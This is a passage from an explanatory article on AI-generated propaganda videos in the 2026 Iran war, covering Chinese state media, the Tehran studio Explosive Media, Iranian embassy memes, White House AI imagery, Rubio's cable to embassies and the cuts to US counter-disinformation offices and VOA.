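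The questions should cover the United States, Trump and China separately, as well as specific claims such as whether traders are abandoning the dollar. Participants would answer before watching, right afterwards and several weeks later. Including people over and under 30 in several countries would test Shi's prediction. Recording their initial views would show whether the film persuades opponents or only pleases people who already agree.

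The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers need about 16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)² people in each group. Here *d* is the difference they hope to detect and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. Take the 0.09-point effect from the TikTok experiment and assume a standard deviation of 0.9:

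16 × (0.9 ÷ 0.09)² = 1,600 people per group

The four groups together would need 6,400 people in each country. If the difference between the AI film and the conventional animation were only half as large, each group would need 6,400, plus more to replace those who did not answer the later surveys.

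## How do Iran and the United States use similar videos, and how has Washington responded?

CCTV's film was one of many AI videos about the Iran war. The best known came from a small group in Tehran and showed Trump as a plastic toy. Iranian embassies posted videos too, and the White House was already publishing AI pictures and war memes for its supporters.

### Lego figures from Tehran

The group first called itself Akhbar Enfejari, Persian for "Explosive News", and later became Explosive Media. It opened accounts on Telegram and Instagram in June 2025, at the time of an earlier war between Israel and Iran. Its first videos were in Persian, with human presenters, and few people watched them. On 7 March 2026, a week into the new war, it switched to English-language AI animations in the style of Lego films, according to *Explosive Media*, a report by RRM Canada, the government unit that tracks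 foreign interference online. The Danish company that makes Lego is not involved.

In one video, Trump falls through a whirlwind of documents about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, while a rap about leaking secrets plays. In another, he holds a sign that reads "VICTORY!" while his trousers burn, and the sign turns out to read "I am a loser".

Blackburn reported in *Pro-Iran groups using AI to troll Trump* that the group told AP its members were Iranians working inside the country to break the West's hold on the media. The group has also described itself as independent and student-led. A representative who used the name "Mr Explosive" told the BBC that the team had fewer than ten people. He first denied working for the Iranian government, then admitted the government was a "customer". In earlier messages, he had said that officials commissioned several projects from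 the group.

Other evidence points to official ties. The authorities had cut most Iranians off from the internet, so a group that could generate and upload polished video probably had permission. Mr Explosive said he was using "journalist internet" that the government had granted. A man who appears in more than twenty of the group's Persian videos is a former member of Saeed Jalili's social media team, according to RRM Canada. Jalili ran for president in 2024 and represents the supreme leader on Iran's national security council. In June 2025, subscribers to his Telegram account were told to follow the man at Explosive Media.

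The evidence linking the group to Jalili is weaker than the evidence that the government is its client. RRM Canada's identification relies partly on a strong resemblance between two people, and a former campaign worker could make videos without Jalili's approval. The group's own admission shows that it was not simply a collection of independent students, though it may still choose its own jokes, as many contractors do.

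Iranian and Russian state media reposted the videos, which soon spread without their help. RRM Canada counted at least 83 million views in March, about 4 million of them from accounts located in Iran or Russia. The count seems to cover Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube but not X, where state outlets helped the first video spread early on, so it may understate their role.

### The embassies join in

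Iran's diplomats were open about who they were. In *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war*, Sikora and Bodnar (2026) compared activity on about 150 X accounts belonging to Iranian embassies and officials during the first 50 days of the war with the 50 days before it.

| | Before the war | First 50 days of the war |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,500 | 40,000 |
| Views | 55 million | 896 million |
| Likes | 660,000 | 22 million |
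| Views per post | About 5,200 | About 22,400 |

Total views rose about sixteenfold, partly because the accounts posted nearly four times as often. Views per post rose about fourfold. Some of that increase must reflect interest in the war, but Sikora and Bodnar argue that the war alone cannot explain it.

When Trump demanded that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's embassy in Zimbabwe replied, "We've lost the keys." Its embassy in South Africa added that the key was under the flowerpot. The embassy in South Africa also shared a German creator's AI video of Trump singing "Blockade, blockade" to the tune of a 1980s pop song. The video drew 8.8 million views. CCTV's film, by contrast, was made by a state broadcaster and then shared by a private user of X.

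Sikora and Bodnar conclude that the jokes changed Iran's image from a repressive theocracy to a witty underdog. Likes cannot prove this, because people may enjoy a joke about Trump and still despise the government that posted it.

### The White House and the penguin

Trump used AI images before Iran's embassies did. Alpert, who served in the Biden administration, describes pictures from the 2024 campaign that showed Trump rescuing children from floods. A later video showed Gaza rebuilt as a Trump resort with a golden statue. Alpert argues that Trump's followers enjoy such images as a version of the world they would like to be true, without taking them literally.

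During the Iran war, the White House published a steady stream of memes with clips from American television and sport. Iran was trying to reach the whole world, but the researcher Darren Linvill told RTÉ that the White House memes targeted Trump's own base and so continued a domestic campaign.

One government's post can give another material for a reply. In January 2026 the White House added Trump to a popular penguin meme in a post about Greenland, and Xinhua replied by putting the penguin on a leash. Xinhua did not have to explain its joke because the audience had already seen the White House's version.

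In April, Trump posted an AI picture of himself as a Jesus-like figure. Iran's embassy in Tajikistan answered with a video in which Jesus knocks Trump into a fiery pit. The video drew 24.1 million views, more than any other embassy post in Sikora and Bodnar's study.

### What the three countries share

Chinese, Iranian and American videos all use AI to turn a dispute into a quick visual joke or a flattering fantasy, and all borrow from popular culture. The Chinese and Iranian makers now understand foreign audiences better. Emma Briant, who studies propaganda, told the BBC that AI tools are trained largely on Western data, which helps authoritarian governments produce material that feels familiar in the West.

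| | Chinese state media | Explosive Media | Iranian embassies | White House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | State and Party outlets | A small studio with the government as a client | The government | The government |
| Is this open? | Yes, on their own accounts | Only partly | Yes | Yes |
| Typical style | Animal fables, songs, captioned jokes | Raps with toy versions of real leaders | Sarcastic replies and remixed memes | Heroic images of Trump, war clips mixed with sport |
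| Main audience | Chinese or foreign, depending on the outlet | English speakers abroad | Foreigners | Trump's American supporters |
| Can citizens mock their own leaders this way? | No | No | No | Yes |

Explosive Media attacks named people, often viciously. One video shows the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drinking blood, which recalls an old antisemitic lie. The group calls its work anti-Zionist. CCTV's eagle has no name, and nobody in the film mentions Epstein. The Chinese film is therefore easier to show to a general audience but less likely to excite Americans who already follow the scandals around Trump.

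The Lego videos had far more recorded views than CCTV's film had on X, but the two counts aren't directly comparable. RRM Canada's figure of 83 million covers a month of videos on several platforms, while AP's figure of a million covers one copy of one film over a few days.

Americans can ridicule their president in the same style. In 2025 the press office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted AI images that parodied Trump's own. The Supreme Court has protected even outrageous parody of public figures since 1988. Officials can still apply pressure. In September 2025 ABC took the comedian Jimmy Kimmel off the air for several days after the head of the broadcasting regulator threatened action over his remarks.

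Beijing and Tehran enjoy cartoons that depict America with animals, but it would be dangerous for their own citizens to draw them that way. Iranian satirists risk prison. In 2015 an Iranian court sentenced the artist Atena Farghadani to more than 12 years in prison on charges that included insulting members of parliament, whom she had drawn as animals. An appeal court later shortened the sentence. Chinese comedians face the limits described earlier.

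### Rubio's instructions to the embassies

At the end of March 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable to American embassies and consulates about "anti-American propaganda". Satter (2026), in *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight ‘anti-American propaganda’*, reported on it for Reuters on 31 March, after The Guardian had revealed its existence. Rubio set five goals, as listed in FDD's *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare* (2026), an analysis from a Washington research institute:

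- counter hostile narratives
- expand access to information
- expose adversaries' behaviour
- promote local voices friendly to the United States
- tell "America's story"

The last goal closely resembles Xi's instruction to tell China's story well. Rubio recommended X and its Community Notes, along with unspecified AI tools. He also told diplomats to coordinate with the Pentagon's psychological operations units, which traditionally try to influence enemy soldiers.

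Rubio wrote of "a direct threat to U.S. national security", but news agencies differed on what he meant. Satter applied the phrase to foreign influence operations and falsehoods, while an AP report carried by Newsday applied it to messaging campaigns by foreign state-controlled media. Xinhua's eagle cartoon fits AP's description, but it fits Satter's only if an openly published cartoon counts as an influence operation. Neither agency reported that Rubio named any of the Chinese animations.

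The plan also called for embassies to recruit local influencers to deliver American-funded messages that would feel local instead of centrally directed, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. If the influencers do not disclose the funding, the United States would be hiding its role much as Explosive Media did. The Pentagon went further during Trump's first term, when its psychological operations teams used fake accounts to spread doubt about China's COVID-19 vaccine, over the objections of State Department officials.

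Rubio had sent a separate cable earlier in March, which suggested that diplomats coordinate with Israeli embassies when asking foreign governments to support the war. Israel was a risky partner for this in Muslim-majority countries. In mid-April, cables from American diplomats described damage to America's reputation in Bahrain, Azerbaijan and Indonesia. The diplomats blamed a fast Iranian campaign of bots and memes, and complained that embassies could mostly share only messages headquarters had approved, according to Aaj TV's *Iran war damaging US reputation and partnerships globally*, which summarised Politico's reporting. Embassies that need permission for each post will struggle to respond quickly to jokes such as "We've lost the keys".

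### The offices Washington closed

On 16 April 2025, less than a year before his cable, Rubio closed the State Department office that specialised in this work, Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (R/FIMI). It had taken over the work of the larger Global Engagement Center, which opened in 2016 and shut in December 2024 when Congress did not renew its mandate. Rubio said R/FIMI had cost more than $50 million a year and had "actively silenced and censored the voices of Americans", according to NV's *US State Department axes anti-propaganda unit* (2025).

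Republicans in Congress supported him on free-speech grounds. Democrats replied that the closure would leave the field to Russia and China, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. In August 2026, Sarah Rogers, the under secretary for public diplomacy, published documents that she said proved the centre had taken part in censorship by proxy during the 2020 election. DiResta (2026) rejected that reading in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*. She has a stake in the dispute because she worked on a 2020 election-monitoring project that Republicans accuse of censorship.

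VOA suffered larger cuts. On 14 March 2025 Trump ordered reductions at its parent, the US Agency for Global Media, which put 1,042 VOA employees on leave. The administration described the cuts as part of shrinking the government. Officials also justified them by objecting to the broadcasters' content, which the law protects from political interference, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules* (2026). The committee supported VOA in court. Other critics noted that paying people not to work had cost taxpayers tens of millions of dollars.

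On 17 March 2026, federal judge Royce Lamberth ruled the cuts unlawful and ordered the staff back to work. An appeals court suspended his order on 31 March, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Satter's article about Rubio's call for an assertive information campaign came out the same day.

By October VOA was broadcasting in eight languages, down from 49, according to *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* by the campaign group Save VOA. Its main English website restarted on 5 October after nearly 19 months, with translated stories from the remaining services, but VOA still had no English broadcasts. The State Department's inspector general found in September that the parent agency could not show it had properly weighed the costs and benefits of its changes. On 10 November an appeals court ruled that officials had illegally fired VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz, because only an independent bipartisan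 board could approve his removal. The ruling protects the director's position but does not by itself restore any language service. Rogers, Trump's nominee to run the parent agency, told senators in July that she was open to resuming more services but gave few details.

VOA is valuable because people can trust its reporting, including reporting that embarrasses Washington. It was never meant to answer Xinhua's jokes with its own. VOA had also examined CGTN's 2024 cartoons about America, though with the mistakes described earlier, and a smaller newsroom can do less of that work.

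### Beijing's replies

The Chinese government does not appear to have answered Rubio's cable publicly. It has usually denied such accusations and made similar ones against the United States. In September 2023 the Global Engagement Center accused Beijing of spending billions of dollars a year on manipulating information abroad. China's Foreign Ministry called the centre a source of disinformation and the United States an "empire of lies". When Trump moved against VOA, Global Times wrote that the American government had discarded its broadcaster "like a dirty rag".

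The countercharge has some basis because the Pentagon has run fake accounts, but American deception does not refute the evidence about Chinese operations. The ministry also presents Chinese diplomacy as much gentler than the cartoons. During the Greenland dispute, its spokesman spoke of "mutual respect and equality" with other countries, LatestLY reported.

### Which responses might work

Jessica Brandt, who formerly led the US intelligence community's centre on foreign influence, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran’s Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here’s How to Push Back* that most American tools against foreign influence are designed to counter covert activity. Sanctions and exposure can work against covert networks, she writes, but not against satire that officials post under their own names. An angry response can also make Washington look afraid of videos featuring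 plastic toys.

Brandt wondered in June whether China would try this kind of AI-assisted humour. Xinhua had already done so with the penguin in January, about six weeks before the Lego videos.

She also wrote that "you can't fact-check a joke". That is only partly true, because a joke can contain a false claim. One Lego video shows Iranian forces capturing an American airman, but US officials say special forces had rescued him. A TikTok commentator who praised the videos as "shockingly accurate" believed another version, in which the rescue was a cover for stealing uranium. Correcting the story about the airman is worthwhile, even if the rap itself can't be fact-checked. The White House's blanket reply that Iranian propaganda "clearly has no basis in reality" is less useful, and it is wrong because the school bombing and the costly interceptors were real.

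Identifying who is behind a video is most useful when the source is unclear. RRM Canada and the BBC gave viewers good reason to doubt Explosive Media's independence, but neither measured whether fewer people watched or believed the videos afterwards. Publicity can also help the videos. Small Wars Journal (2026) noted that nearly every major international news outlet had covered them, often as a novelty, and had almost certainly drawn more attention to them. For CCTV's film, the copy that most obviously needs its source identified is the one a private user posted on X. A Community Note naming the broadcaster would help viewers there more than an AI label.

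The evidence for counter-messaging is slightly better. In the 19-country experiment, people who saw one Chinese and one American video favoured China's political model much less often than people who saw two Chinese ones. They had also seen one fewer Chinese video, so the American video may not explain the whole difference. FDD supports Rubio's plan but warns that messages can backfire if they seem manipulative or ignore local feeling. It cites Niger, where Russian influence operations helped create the conditions in which the United States lost a $280 million base. A coup and years of local politics also contributed, so better embassy messaging might not have saved the base.

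Facts may help Washington answer these videos better than slogans would. The kittens' school is one of the strongest scenes in CCTV's film, and as of late November the Pentagon had still not published its findings on the Minab bombing. A frank account of the bombing would give diplomats something to say about the scene, though the scene would be just as painful.

Restricting the videos raises the most serious objections and has not worked well. YouTube removed Explosive Media's channel more than once for "violent content", and Instagram suspended its account before restoring it. According to the BBC, new accounts appeared almost as quickly as old ones were taken down. Platforms may set their own rules, but a government ban on openly published cartoons would conflict with Americans' right to receive foreign political material. Officials who quietly pressed platforms to remove the cartoons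 would be doing what Rubio accused the closed office of doing.
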